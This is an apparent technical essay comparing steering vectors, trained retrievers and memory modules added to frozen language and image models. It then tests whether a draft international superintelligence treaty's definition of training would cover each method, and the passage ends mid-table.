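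More than one set of vectors can also work. Cai and colleagues trained a first set, then a second at right angles to it in every layer, and continued this way until they had eight. On science questions with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first set scored 67.5% and the eighth 62.0%. Sinii and colleagues had tried something similar at layers 14 and 15 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but neither of their two alternative vectors matched the original. Cai and colleagues probably had more room for alternatives because they worked in 16 layers at once.

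### Image and video models

The strongest evidence for this kind of compression comes from image generators. These models start from random noise and turn it into an image over several steps, and at each step the network predicts the direction in which to change the image, called the velocity. Companies and researchers use reinforcement learning to make the images more attractive, or to get the right words on a sign. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, took eight public models trained in this way and fitted vectors in the original, frozen versions. The loss was the squared difference between the two models' velocities:

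loss(s) = average of ‖velocity(base + s) − velocity(RL-trained model)‖²

The vectors were the same for every prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had separate sets for early and late steps, and for the two passes the model makes at each step, one with the prompt and one without. With 47 outputs of width 1,536, this comes to 47 × 1,536 × 2 × 2 = 288,768 values. The original developers' LoRA had 65 times as many.

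The table gives the percentage of the reinforcement-learning gain that the vectors recovered. The averaged vectors come from subtracting the original model's activations from the trained model's, with no fitting.

| Base model | What the reward measured | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Human preference | 61.0 | 90.8 |
| Same, trained without a penalty for drifting from the base | Human preference | 70.8 | 95.2 |
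| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Correct text in the image | 21.5 | 94.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Correct objects and arrangement | 12.2 | 95.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (PickScore) | 64.7 | 90.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0 | 96.3 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B, video | Human preference | 59.3 | 111.9 |
| Wan2.2-5B, video | Visual reasoning, by fixed rules | 60.8 | 89.8 |

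The fitted vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain from reinforcement learning on the six image models. On the first video model, they beat the model they were fitted to match, which is possible because the fitting matched its velocities, not its reward. The averaged vectors did worst on text and on arranging objects. For text, the part of the fitted vectors at right angles to the averaged ones kept 96% of the gain, so the averaged vectors pointed in almost entirely the wrong direction.

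Results in robot control are mixed. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives vectors from reinforcement learning's effect on activations and adds them to an untrained policy. The vectors recovered 50.0%, 60.3% and 89.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning on three groups of tasks, using the best of four strengths for each group. On one group, the two highest strengths made the robot perform worse than it did without the vectors.

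Meral and colleagues also trained vectors directly on reward, without copying a model. On Stable Diffusion, these vectors reached 104.6% of the original gain for text and 103.6% for human preference. In a test with 25 people, their images were about as popular as those from the fully reinforced models. Since vectors of the same form could reach the full gain, the few per cent that the fitted vectors had missed were due to the fitting.

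An earlier method that fits a single prompt token to a reinforced model recovered far less of the gain, only 7% to 32% on the same three kinds of reward. It uses one vector instead of 188, so the comparison doesn't show how well a longer soft prompt would do.

How can the same vector fix the spelling of a different word in each image? In Stable Diffusion, the parts of the image attend to the words of the prompt, and most of the vectors' effect passes through this step. When Meral and colleagues replaced the words' keys and values with those from the original model, only 20.5% of the gain for text remained, and 10.5% of the gain for human preference. If the vectors shift every word's key by the same amount δ, then the share of attention m that an image position gives to the prompt changes as follows:

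m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) × exp(q · δ / √d)

Here q is the position's query and d is the query's length. The vector is constant, but its effect depends on the query. Suppose two positions each give 20% of their attention to the prompt. If the exponential is 4 for the first position and 1 for the second, the first position's share rises to 50% and the second's stays at 20%. The relative attention among the prompt's words stays the same at this step, as it does with a prefix.

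Vectors did less well when they had to copy what a model had learned from examples. Meral and colleagues tested this with DreamBooth, a method that teaches an image model a new subject from a few pictures. They invented six people, taught each to FLUX.1-dev with a LoRA, and fitted vectors to the result. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in facial similarity, while a small LoRA, the same size as the vectors, recovered 81% to 91%. With four other subjects that the original model couldn't draw, the vectors recovered 73% to 95% of the gain in similarity and the small LoRA 94% to 100%. The vectors got the general appearance right but missed details such as the painted face of a toy cat. On the models trained with reinforcement learning, a LoRA of the same size had no detectable advantage, and on the first video model it did much worse than the vectors.

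### Whether the vectors only elicit

These vectors may only elicit abilities the frozen model already has, since the same constant goes into every computation and anything specific to a problem must come from the model. If the vectors also reproduce the gains of reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning would itself be mostly elicitation. Meral and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about their image models. Sinii and colleagues note that researchers widely view steering vectors as amplifying what a model already computes, but that view is an assumption about the method, and their experiments test it only in part.

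The test with "To" is the best direct evidence that the untrained model already had part of the ability, because writing that one ordinary word gave it a large part of the gain. The gain from always choosing the most likely token has the same explanation. Meral and colleagues found similar evidence for images. They selected prompts about objects and their arrangement on which the original model had failed three times with different starting noise. On a fourth try, the original model succeeded on 14.9% of them, so it could already draw many of these scenes, though only rarely. The reinforced model succeeded on 79%, and the vectors recovered 97.7% of the improvement.

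The small size of the vectors is weaker evidence. At the 2 bits per value estimated for ordinary weights, 131,072 values could hold about 32 kilobytes, which is enough for a short program. Adding a constant can also activate parts of the network that the base model never used on similar inputs. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(x − 3) outputs zero for every x below 3. Adding 4 to its input makes it compute ReLU(x + 1), which varies with x when x is above −1, even though the weights are the same. Whether this counts as a new ability or an existing one brought out depends partly on the definition.

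Vectors did badly with teachers not trained by reinforcement learning, but these teachers may just write in a different style, which can require different corrections for different tokens without any new skill. The invented people are a better test because the base model could not have known their faces. The vectors still recovered more than two thirds of the gain, presumably by combining features the model could already draw, so recovering a high share does not prove that nothing new was learned. The comparison with a LoRA of equal size is more informative, since the LoRA did better than the vectors on the new faces but no better on most of the models trained by reinforcement learning.

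A more direct test is whether the untrained model could have solved the same problems with more attempts. If it succeeds with probability p each time, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 5%, that is 96% for 64 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied this test to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one of the models on which the 2025 paper trained vectors. The test used 29 GSM8K problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved all 29. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work by Yue and colleagues, which concluded more broadly that reinforcement learning made success on the first attempt more likely without extending the range of problems a model could solve.

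*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines reinforcement learning as an expansion of a model's capabilities if the trained model solves a problem that the base model cannot solve in any number of attempts. Otherwise, the training only makes the model more efficient. Taken literally, this definition makes expansion almost impossible. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples from all tokens will eventually write any answer that fits within its length limit. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and few people would say that it can solve the problem. The definition therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts, and where to set it is a practical choice.

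*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. It tracked features, which are patterns in a model's activations, during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Thirteen of them had no measurable connection to reasoning in the first few checkpoints and a clear one by the end, and the paper concludes that training created them. This is good evidence that the model changed internally, but it does not show that the model can solve problems it could not solve before. The study of the 29 problems also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning itself, though learning the expected format had a much larger effect.

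The two sides may be describing different kinds of training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that raising the probability of rare successes is elicitation, while creating an ability requires changing how the model arrives at its attempts, through search, tools or new information. Reinforcement learning can be part of either. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise finds that the limits depend on the base model, the task and the length of training. In the simple method above, a problem gives no signal if every attempt fails, so short training on a fixed set of problems should mostly elicit existing abilities. In longer training, success on easier problems could lead to occasional successes on harder ones, which would then also provide a signal.

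The experiments with vectors mostly involve eliciting existing abilities rather than adding new ones. The language models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models, and several had already received extensive training in reasoning. Cai and colleagues ran their Qwen3 models with the built-in "thinking" mode switched off, so part of the gain may have come from restoring an ability the developer had already trained. They did not test tasks in which a model acts over many steps, or training on human preferences. The language-model studies also did not check whether a model with vectors could solve problems that its base model fails in hundreds of attempts, which would be the clearest sign that a vector had added an ability.

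## Retrievers and memory modules trained around a frozen model

Training a soft prompt, a trained cache or a steering vector by gradient descent means passing gradients back through the base model, which requires access to its weights. Developers can train retrievers and some memory modules without passing gradients through the base model. A retriever puts stored text before the user's question, and training it requires only the probabilities the base model outputs. A memory module can be a complete neural network that a developer trains separately and then connects to the frozen base model, and it may be larger than the base model.

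### Learning which documents help

A typical retriever is a neural network that turns text into a vector. A developer runs it on every document in a collection and stores the vectors in an index. When a user submits text x, the retriever turns it into a vector too, and software finds the documents with the most similar vectors. The similarity s(d, x) is the cosine of the angle between the vectors for document d and text x, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

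Similar documents are not always useful ones. Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, therefore trained a retriever to prefer documents that improve a frozen language model's predictions. Each training example had a text x and its true continuation y. The retriever found 20 documents, and the researchers put each one before x in turn and recorded the probability P_LM(y | d, x) that the model gave to y. They then turned the similarities and these probabilities into two distributions over the same documents:

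P(d) = exp(s(d, x)/γ) / Σ exp(s(d′, x)/γ)

Q(d) = exp(P_LM(y | d, x)/β) / Σ exp(P_LM(y | d′, x)/β)

loss = KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(d) log(P(d)/Q(d))

The sums run over the retrieved documents, written d′ in the first two formulas and d in the third. The constants γ and β, both 0.1 in REPLUG, control how strongly each distribution favours the highest scores. Gradient descent changes the retriever's weights to bring P closer to Q.

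Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. Document A describes the bridge's design, B gives its history, and C is about another bridge in the same town.

| Document | Similarity | P | Model's probability for the right date | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The loss is about 0.94. A gradient step lowers A's similarity, raises B's by about as much and barely changes C's. After training on many such examples, the retriever should rank histories above design notes when someone asks when something happened.

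The real continuations were 128 tokens long. The probability of any exact passage of that length is so close to zero that every document would get nearly the same Q. The researchers presumably used a per-token average instead.

The language model appears only in Q, which the training treats as a fixed target, so the model runs only forward passes and no gradient passes through it. Shi and colleagues got their scores from Curie, a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered only as an online service. An ordinary customer could therefore do this training if the service returned probabilities, and to the operator the queries would look like ordinary use. Over 25,000 steps of 64 examples with 20 documents each, the frozen model would process about 12 billion tokens, which would take about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

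### REPLUG and RETRO

The first two rows of the table give bits per byte, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. The last row gives the percentage accuracy on MMLU of Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code. The "existing retriever" is the one Shi and colleagues started from.

| Frozen model | No retrieval | Existing retriever | Retriever trained on Curie's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
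| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| GPT-3 Davinci, 175 billion | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Codex, 175 billion (MMLU) | 68.3 | 71.4 | 71.8 |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model documents. On MMLU, the existing retriever added 3.1 points, and training it further added only 0.4. But a retriever trained with one model's scores also helped other models, including one 26 times as large. The system was slower because it ran the language model once for each of ten documents and then averaged the predictions.

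Training a retriever can matter more on questions that need several pieces of evidence. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on more than one Wikipedia article, *LMMR* (2026) reports that training the retriever raised F1 from 57.9 to 61.5 with almost the same amount of retrieved text.

RETRO, an earlier DeepMind system, freezes the retriever and trains the part that reads the documents. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, split text into 64-token chunks and looked up similar passages for each. A small encoder processes the passages, and extra attention layers inside the language model use the encoder's output when the model predicts the next chunk.

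Most of the models in the RETRO paper were trained from scratch, but one experiment froze a finished model and trained only the encoder and the new attention layers. For the 7-billion-parameter model, these came to less than 10% of the weights. Training used 6 million sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3% of the number used in pretraining. The retrofitted models soon outperformed the originals and came close to RETRO models trained from scratch. With retrieval switched off, they performed exactly as before.

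In a smaller test, the results depended heavily on the stored text. The test measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. On Wikitext-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, a frozen model had a perplexity of 22.96 alone and 18.97 with trained RETRO layers and a database of 4 billion tokens from Wikipedia. Borgeaud and colleagues then switched to larger databases without further training, and perplexity fell to 10.23 with 174 billion tokens of web text and to 3.92 with 1.8 trillion tokens from many sources. The last figure is so low partly because the largest database contained passages that overlapped with the test articles.

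### Agents that learn which past cases to use

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine. Several recent agents improve by storing records of past tasks and learning which ones to retrieve, while the model's weights stay fixed.

In *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 makes a plan and a second OpenAI model carries it out. After each task, the software stores a case consisting of the task, the plan and whether it succeeded. For a new task s, it retrieves a few old cases and puts them in the planner's prompt. The simple version chooses the most similar cases. The trained version uses a two-layer neural network to estimate Q(s, c), the probability that case c will lead to success. If r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the loss is:

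loss = −r log Q(s, c) − (1 − r) log(1 − Q(s, c))

If the network gives a case a probability of 0.7, the loss is about 0.36 if the agent succeeds and 1.2 if it fails. The abstract describes learning "without gradient updates", which is true of the language models but not of this small network.

Zhou and colleagues compared three versions over five passes through DeepResearcher, a collection of seven question sets that the agent answers using web search. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

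| Version of the agent | First pass | Fifth pass |
|---|---|---|
| No stored cases | 78.65 | 84.47 |
| Cases chosen by similarity | 79.84 | 84.85 |
| Cases chosen by the trained network | 80.46 | 85.44 |

The agent scored about 0.6 points higher with the trained network than with similarity in both passes. Over five passes, the agent without cases improved by 5.8 points, more than either version with cases. Most of the rise must therefore come from something other than learning from memory, although the paper treats it as evidence for such learning.

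Having cases at all produced a larger benefit in another of the paper's tests. On the same benchmark, the agent scored 80.4% with cases and 72.2% without. Cases from four of the question sets also raised scores on the other three by 4.7 to 9.6 points. These gains come mainly from stored text, and trained values contribute a small amount.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, do without a neural network for choosing cases and give each stored case a usefulness score Q. Whenever the agent uses a case, the software updates its score:

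Q_new = Q_old + α(r − Q_old)

With α at 0.1, a case's Q that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a success and drops to 0.495 if the next attempt fails. The software first discards cases that are not similar enough to the new task, then ranks the rest by a weighted sum of similarity and Q, which worked best with equal weights.

The fairest test gave the agents new tasks after the memory had stopped changing. Averaged over four benchmarks for coding, operating systems, databases and a simulated household, the agents succeeded on 70.9% of tasks without memory, 76.5% with cases chosen by similarity and 79.4% with MemRL. The two memory systems also wrote their cases differently, so MemRL's scores for choosing cases may not account for all of its 2.9-point lead over similarity.

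MemRL's most striking result is weaker evidence of learning, because the agent saw the same questions on every pass and received feedback on its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 35.7% without memory and 57.0% on its tenth pass with MemRL. A version that could use only its own earlier attempts at each question solved 61.0% of them at least once, compared with 60.6% for full MemRL, so experience with other questions apparently added nothing.

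The update for Q is exactly one step of gradient descent on the loss ½(r − Q)² with learning rate α, so although the paper calls its method non-parametric, the update can be described either as keeping a running average or as training one parameter per case. *Memento-Skills* (2026) does not use even these numbers. Its agent rewrites a library of code, prompts and instructions in response to feedback, so everything it learns is text.

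### Memory Decoder

A memory module can also supply its own predictions. The best-known design, Memory Decoder, builds on an older method called kNN-LM. In kNN-LM, a developer runs a language model over a collection of text and stores the hidden state at every position, along with the token that came next. When the model predicts new text, software finds the stored states closest to the current one and builds a probability distribution from their next tokens, giving closer states more weight. The final prediction mixes this distribution with the model's own probabilities. Even with the smallest GPT-2, the store takes up nearly 500 GB for the 100 million tokens of Wikitext-103.

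Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Decoder*, trained a small transformer to predict the votes directly, so that nobody needs the store afterwards. Its loss has two equal parts:

loss = ½ KL(p_kNN ‖ p_Mem) − ½ log p_Mem(y)

The first part rewards the memory for matching the votes, and the second for predicting the actual next token y. In use, the base model and the memory both process the text x, and software mixes their predictions:

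p(y | x) = α p_Mem(y | x) + (1 − α) p_base(y | x)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers chose it using validation data. In one of their examples, an actor "starred alongside actors Mark Strong and Derek Jacobi". The base model assigned "Jacobi" a probability of 0.12%, and the memory assigned it 68.94%. With α at 0.5, the mixture assigns it 34.5%, and the loss on that token falls from 6.7 to 1.1. In another sentence, the next word was "on", and the base model assigned it 45.5% and the memory 40.1%. The mixture assigns it 42.8%, and the loss rises only from 0.79 to 0.85. At this setting, mixing adds at most log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss on any token, because the mixture keeps at least half of the base model's probability.

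Cao and colleagues trained memories of 0.5 billion parameters on clinical notes from a hospital database, financial news from 2024, and Canadian decisions on refugee status. The table gives the perplexity of Qwen2.5 models with and without the memory.

| Base model | Clinical notes | Financial news | Refugee decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 17.0 → 3.7 | 16.0 → 3.9 | 9.9 → 4.6 |
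| 1.5 billion | 11.3 → 3.7 | 11.2 → 3.6 | 7.4 → 4.3 |
| 7 billion | 8.2 → 3.6 | 8.6 → 3.4 | 5.9 → 4.0 |
| 72 billion | 5.9 → 3.4 | 6.8 → 3.2 | 4.8 → 3.7 |

With its memory, the smallest model predicted all three kinds of text better than the 72-billion-parameter model did without one. The size of the base model hardly mattered when the memory was used, which suggests that the predictions came mostly from the memory. These texts contain many stock phrases, and predicting the wording of clinical notes does not demonstrate medical skill. A LoRA with about as many values as the memory did worse on the notes and the news, but on the 7-billion-parameter model it did slightly better on the refugee decisions, at 3.8.

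Freezing the base model protected its other abilities. In a test on nine language tasks, adding memories trained on Wikipedia text raised the average score from 67.5 to 69.8. Training all the base model's weights on the same text instead lowered it to 60.8.

Cao and colleagues trained the memory without using the 72-billion-parameter model. They built the store with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and initialized the memory from a 0.5-billion-parameter one. A trained memory works with any base model that uses the same tokens. To move it to Llama models, which split text differently, they replaced its input and output layers and retrained it with 10% of the original training budget.

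### A memory larger than its base model

Memory Decoder is itself a language model, a transformer that assigns a probability to every possible next token. To test how much its special training mattered, Cao and colleagues replaced it with a model of the same size that had ordinary training on the same text. Averaged over four sizes of GPT-2, perplexity was 18.3 without an added model, 13.9 with the ordinary model and 12.0 with Memory Decoder, so the ordinary model gave 70% of Memory Decoder's improvement.

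In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained much larger memories, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of general text. The base models came from Pythia, a family of open research models. The scores are averages over 17 benchmarks.

| System | Total parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.4 billion | 29.86 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 36.30 |
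| Pythia-12B | 12 billion | 37.24 |
| Pythia-410M with 6.9-billion-parameter memory | 7.3 billion | 37.34 |
| Pythia-6.9B with 6.9-billion-parameter memory | 13.8 billion | 37.79 |

The paper emphasises that a small base model with a memory beat a 12-billion-parameter model. However, the memory started as a copy of Pythia-6.9B, so it was 17 times the size of the base model and already a capable language model. Using Pythia-6.9B alone instead of Pythia-410M would give 6.4 of the 7.5 points gained. The remaining 1.1 points may come partly from extra training, because the memory was trained on 300 billion tokens after the original model's pretraining. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that extra training took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

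Smaller memories for particular subjects are better evidence for the method. Wei and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter memories for biology, law and finance and attached them to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The average score across the three subjects rose by 9 to 10 points at every model size. With the 14-billion-parameter model, scores rose from 4.0 to 22.0 in biology, from 35.5 to 44.4 in law and from 44.3 to 47.3 in finance. The biology memory's training instructions came from the same collection as the test, so part of the biology gain may reflect practice on the same kinds of task.

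For biology and law, they also repeated the comparison with an ordinary second model, matching its data, size and training compute to the memory's.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B alone | With ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model | With 1.7-billion-parameter memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4.8 | 11.3 | 20.0 |
| Law | 32.7 | 38.0 | 41.9 |

The ordinary model achieved 43% of the memory's gain in biology and 57% in law. The special training therefore helps, but the memory is still a second language model.

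In the mixing formula, α sets the weight given to the memory's predictions, from none at 0 to all at 1. The base model's own weights stay the same at every setting. A developer could train a strong new model, call it a memory, mix it with an old model at α = 0.99 and truthfully report that the old model had not changed. Legal definitions may well treat such a memory as a model in its own right.

Other memories need the base model to run. *MLP Memory*, an earlier design from the same group, consists of feedforward blocks without attention, and *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) uses the same structure with different training. Its memory has its own weights and output layer, but it takes in the frozen model's hidden state near the last layer and turns it into scores for every token in the vocabulary. That hidden state is the memory's only source of information about the earlier text.

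*Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs* (2026) describes a trained branch inside the decoder that reads from a memory. A trained gate controls how much of the result is added to the hidden state. The gate starts almost closed, so at first the model behaves nearly as it would without the branch.

### Memory layers and Engram

Some architectures include large trained tables that developers also call memory. In a memory layer, a query q selects from a list of trained keys K and values V:

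I = indices of the k largest entries of Kq

y = softmax(K_I q) V_I

A memory layer works like attention, except that its keys and values are parameters rather than computed from the text. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced a fast way to search a very long list of keys. A 12-layer model with one memory layer outperformed a 24-layer model and ran twice as fast. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) used several million pairs of keys and values. The memory layer replaces a feedforward network, so despite its unusual structure it is an ordinary part of the model.

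Engram, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, looks up short phrases instead. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe how it works at each position:

1. Software takes the last few tokens, for example the last two and the last three, and removes differences such as capital letters.
2. Fixed hash functions turn each short sequence into row numbers in several tables. Different phrases can share a row, and using several tables limits the confusion.
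3. The model joins the vectors in those rows into one memory vector e and multiplies it by trained matrices to get a key k and a value v.
4. The model compares the key with the hidden state h and computes a gate between 0 and 1: g = σ(norm(h) · norm(k) / √d), where σ is the logistic function and d is the width of the hidden state.
5. It multiplies v by g and, after a small further computation, adds the result to the hidden state.

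If a phrase doesn't fit the wider context, the gate can move close to zero. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), the gates open mostly for multi-token names and fixed phrases.

The row numbers depend only on the text, so software can fetch the rows before the model needs them. During training, Cheng and colleagues spread the tables over many GPUs, and the backward pass sent gradients to the rows in use. For inference, they moved the tables to the server's main memory, where a table of 100 billion parameters slowed the model by less than 3%. The rows for rare phrases could be stored on a solid-state drive. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes keeping the tables in a memory pool.

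Engram's tables can be stored on another machine, but they are part of the model because they were trained together with its other weights. Cheng and colleagues compared a 27-billion-parameter Engram model with an ordinary model that had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of compute. The Engram model scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They found that its early layers no longer had to work out the meaning of common phrases, which left more of the network for reasoning. Removing the tables would probably damage the model, whereas removing the added layers from a retrofitted RETRO model restores the original model exactly.

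*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model that DeepSeek released in September, gives 552 billion parameters for the main network and 196 billion for the Engram tables. The abstract mentions only the first number, which leaves out 26% of the total.

A developer could also freeze a finished model and then train a table for it. That table would be made of external parameters, even if its file looked just like DeepSeek's. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether the other weights were changing while the table trained. A lookup memory may need no training. *NGM* (2026) builds vectors for short phrases from the frozen model's token embeddings while the model runs.

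### Stored text, stored vectors and trained networks

These systems are all described as "memory", but they store different things. The table separates them by where their stored content comes from and whether they can produce text without the base model.

| What the system stores | Examples | Where the content comes from | Can produce text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | REPLUG's documents, Memento's cases | People or models write it | No |
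| Vectors computed from text | A retriever's index, the kNN-LM store | Forward passes | No |
| Vectors trained directly | Engram's tables, trained caches | Gradient descent | No |
| Networks that find or read information | REPLUG's retriever, RETRO's added layers | Gradient descent | No |
| Networks that predict text from text | Memory Decoder | Gradient descent | Yes |

A kNN-LM store holds vectors that a model computes from text. Gradient descent never adjusts these vectors directly, and anyone with the same text and model can compute them again. Computed vectors like these are easy to mistake for trained parameters. A store for Wikipedia has 1,024 numbers for each of 4 billion tokens, or about 4 trillion numbers, which is more than five times the number of parameters in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, including its tables. Borgeaud and colleagues put the store's size at 15 terabytes.

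What REPLUG's retriever learned is in its weights. The vectors in its index also changed during training, but only because Shi and colleagues recomputed them every 3,000 steps by applying the updated weights to each document.

*Memorilla* (2026) combines several of these parts. It connects a frozen document encoder to a frozen language model through a trained module of 194 million parameters, which turns each document's vectors into a form the language model can use. The module mostly gives the model access to information contained in the documents. When the researchers removed the real documents, the score on FactKG, a fact-checking test, fell by 5.9 points. They also trained a LoRA of similar size on the same examples without documents, and it scored lower on every main measure, although two of the gaps were small enough to be due to chance.

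The difference matters when someone needs to remove information. Deleting a document and its vectors from a text store keeps it out of later answers. Memory Decoder has no entry to delete, because training spreads the information through its weights. When Wei and colleagues gave their biology memory the first eight tokens of answers from its training data, it reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly in 49.7% of cases, compared with 42.4% for the ordinary model trained on the same data.

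## A draft superintelligence agreement read against each case

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence. The team, from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft defines training and states its limits in FLOP, so readers can work out whether it would cover training a soft prompt or a memory module.

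Parties would promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce such a system, the draft also restricts earlier steps. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. A run above 10²² FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. Parties would also move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities, and would ban or monitor research that advances general AI capabilities. No state has adopted the draft, and its authors write that the political will for it does not yet exist.

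The November text is still current. It revised *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues kept the same thresholds in a shorter conference version, published in July 2026, and referred readers to the November text for the agreement's articles. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement also gives the same thresholds.

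These limits are strict compared with other proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements, and only this draft sets a numerical cap on post-training. The others that set a strict limit put it between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, 10 to 1,000 times higher.

### How Article II defines training

Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based methods or by other kinds of search or learning, and lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among the examples. It defines parameters as "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network" and gives weights and biases as examples, so parameters can include numbers that are neither. Under this definition, whether a number is a parameter depends on what it does in the network, not on which file holds it.

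The phrase "an AI's parameters" is less clear, because it could mean the parameters of the base model alone or of everything that runs with it as well. The draft defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring abilities such as planning and learning. A base model with a trained cache loaded is such a system, and the cache is part of it. A developer who wanted to avoid the rule would argue that the AI is the pretrained model and that the cache is something the model reads.

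Another definition in Article II seems to support the developer. It describes "methods used to create frontier models" and excludes "methods that do not change the parameters of a trained model", with prompting as the example. Training a soft prompt changes none of the trained model's parameters, so on a literal reading the exclusion applies.

But this exclusion doesn't limit the caps on training. The defined phrase set the scope of the research ban in Article VIII of the earlier treaty draft. The November draft rewrote Article VIII without the phrase, which now appears in none of the other articles. The two definitions also use different words, and a lawyer could argue that "an AI's parameters" is deliberately broader than "the parameters of a trained model". The exclusion is still some evidence of what the drafters had in mind, since they evidently thought of prompting as something other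 than training.

### Applying the definition to each case

**Soft prompts.** The best argument against coverage is that a soft prompt is an input, part of the information that the network propagates, and only the weights specify how the network propagates it. The argument for coverage is that gradient descent sets the vectors, which then stay fixed and affect how the network processes every later input, as weights do. The same vectors would plainly be parameters if they were stored as extra rows in the embedding table, and it would be odd if moving them to a separate file took their training outside the agreement.

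The agreement seems better read as covering soft prompts, but that reading could also bring in ordinary text. Developers can use software to search thousands of written prompts for the one that scores best. If a soft prompt counts as a set of parameters, the words chosen this way might count too. The drafters' treatment of prompting suggests they would not want this result. They could avoid it by limiting parameters to numerical values that training adjusts directly.

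**Trained caches.** The case for counting a trained cache as a set of parameters is stronger, because its keys and values act inside every attention layer. The developer's best reply is that an ordinary key-value cache has the same format, and nobody would call reading a document a training run. The word "optimizes" distinguishes the two, because training adjusts a trained cache such as a Cartridge to improve it, while a forward pass computes an ordinary cache without any such adjustment. Attention Matching is harder to classify because it uses least squares instead of gradient descent, but the draft's reference to other search and learning methods is probably broad enough to include it.

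Steering vectors are the easiest of the small cases, because a steering vector can have the same effect as a bias, and the draft names biases. The definition covers the process that produced the vector, even if a developer argues that adding it at run time only adjusts a finished model's activations. But a vector made by subtracting one set of average activations from another would probably fall outside the definition, since no step optimises it.

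**Retrievers.** Training REPLUG's retriever changes the weights of a neural network, so it fits the draft's definition of training even if the retriever and the language model count as separate systems. One objection is that a search component may not be an AI at all. The drafters concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and that it should exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheckers. Memento and MemRL both learn which past cases an agent should use, but the draft might treat only Memento's learning as training. Memento trains a small network to choose cases, which the definition covers. MemRL keeps one usefulness score per case, and those scores determine which text enters the prompt without specifying how a network processes it.

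**Memory modules.** A memory such as Memory Decoder is a language model with its own weights, so training it clearly falls within the definition. Any dispute would be about which cap applies. The draft treats any training of an AI that existed before the agreement as post-training, with a limit of 10²³ FLOP. A developer who trained a memory from random starting values could call it a new AI and claim the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector could answer that the lower limit applies because the memory exists only to improve a model that predates the agreement. Wei and colleagues started their largest memory from a copy of Pythia-6.9B, so the lower limit would have applied to it in any case.

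### A clause limited to the base model's weights

The table compares the draft's definition of a training run with a hypothetical alternative that defines it as any process that changes the base model's weights.

| What the developer trains | Draft's definition | Clause limited to the base model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt in its own file | Probably covered | Not covered |
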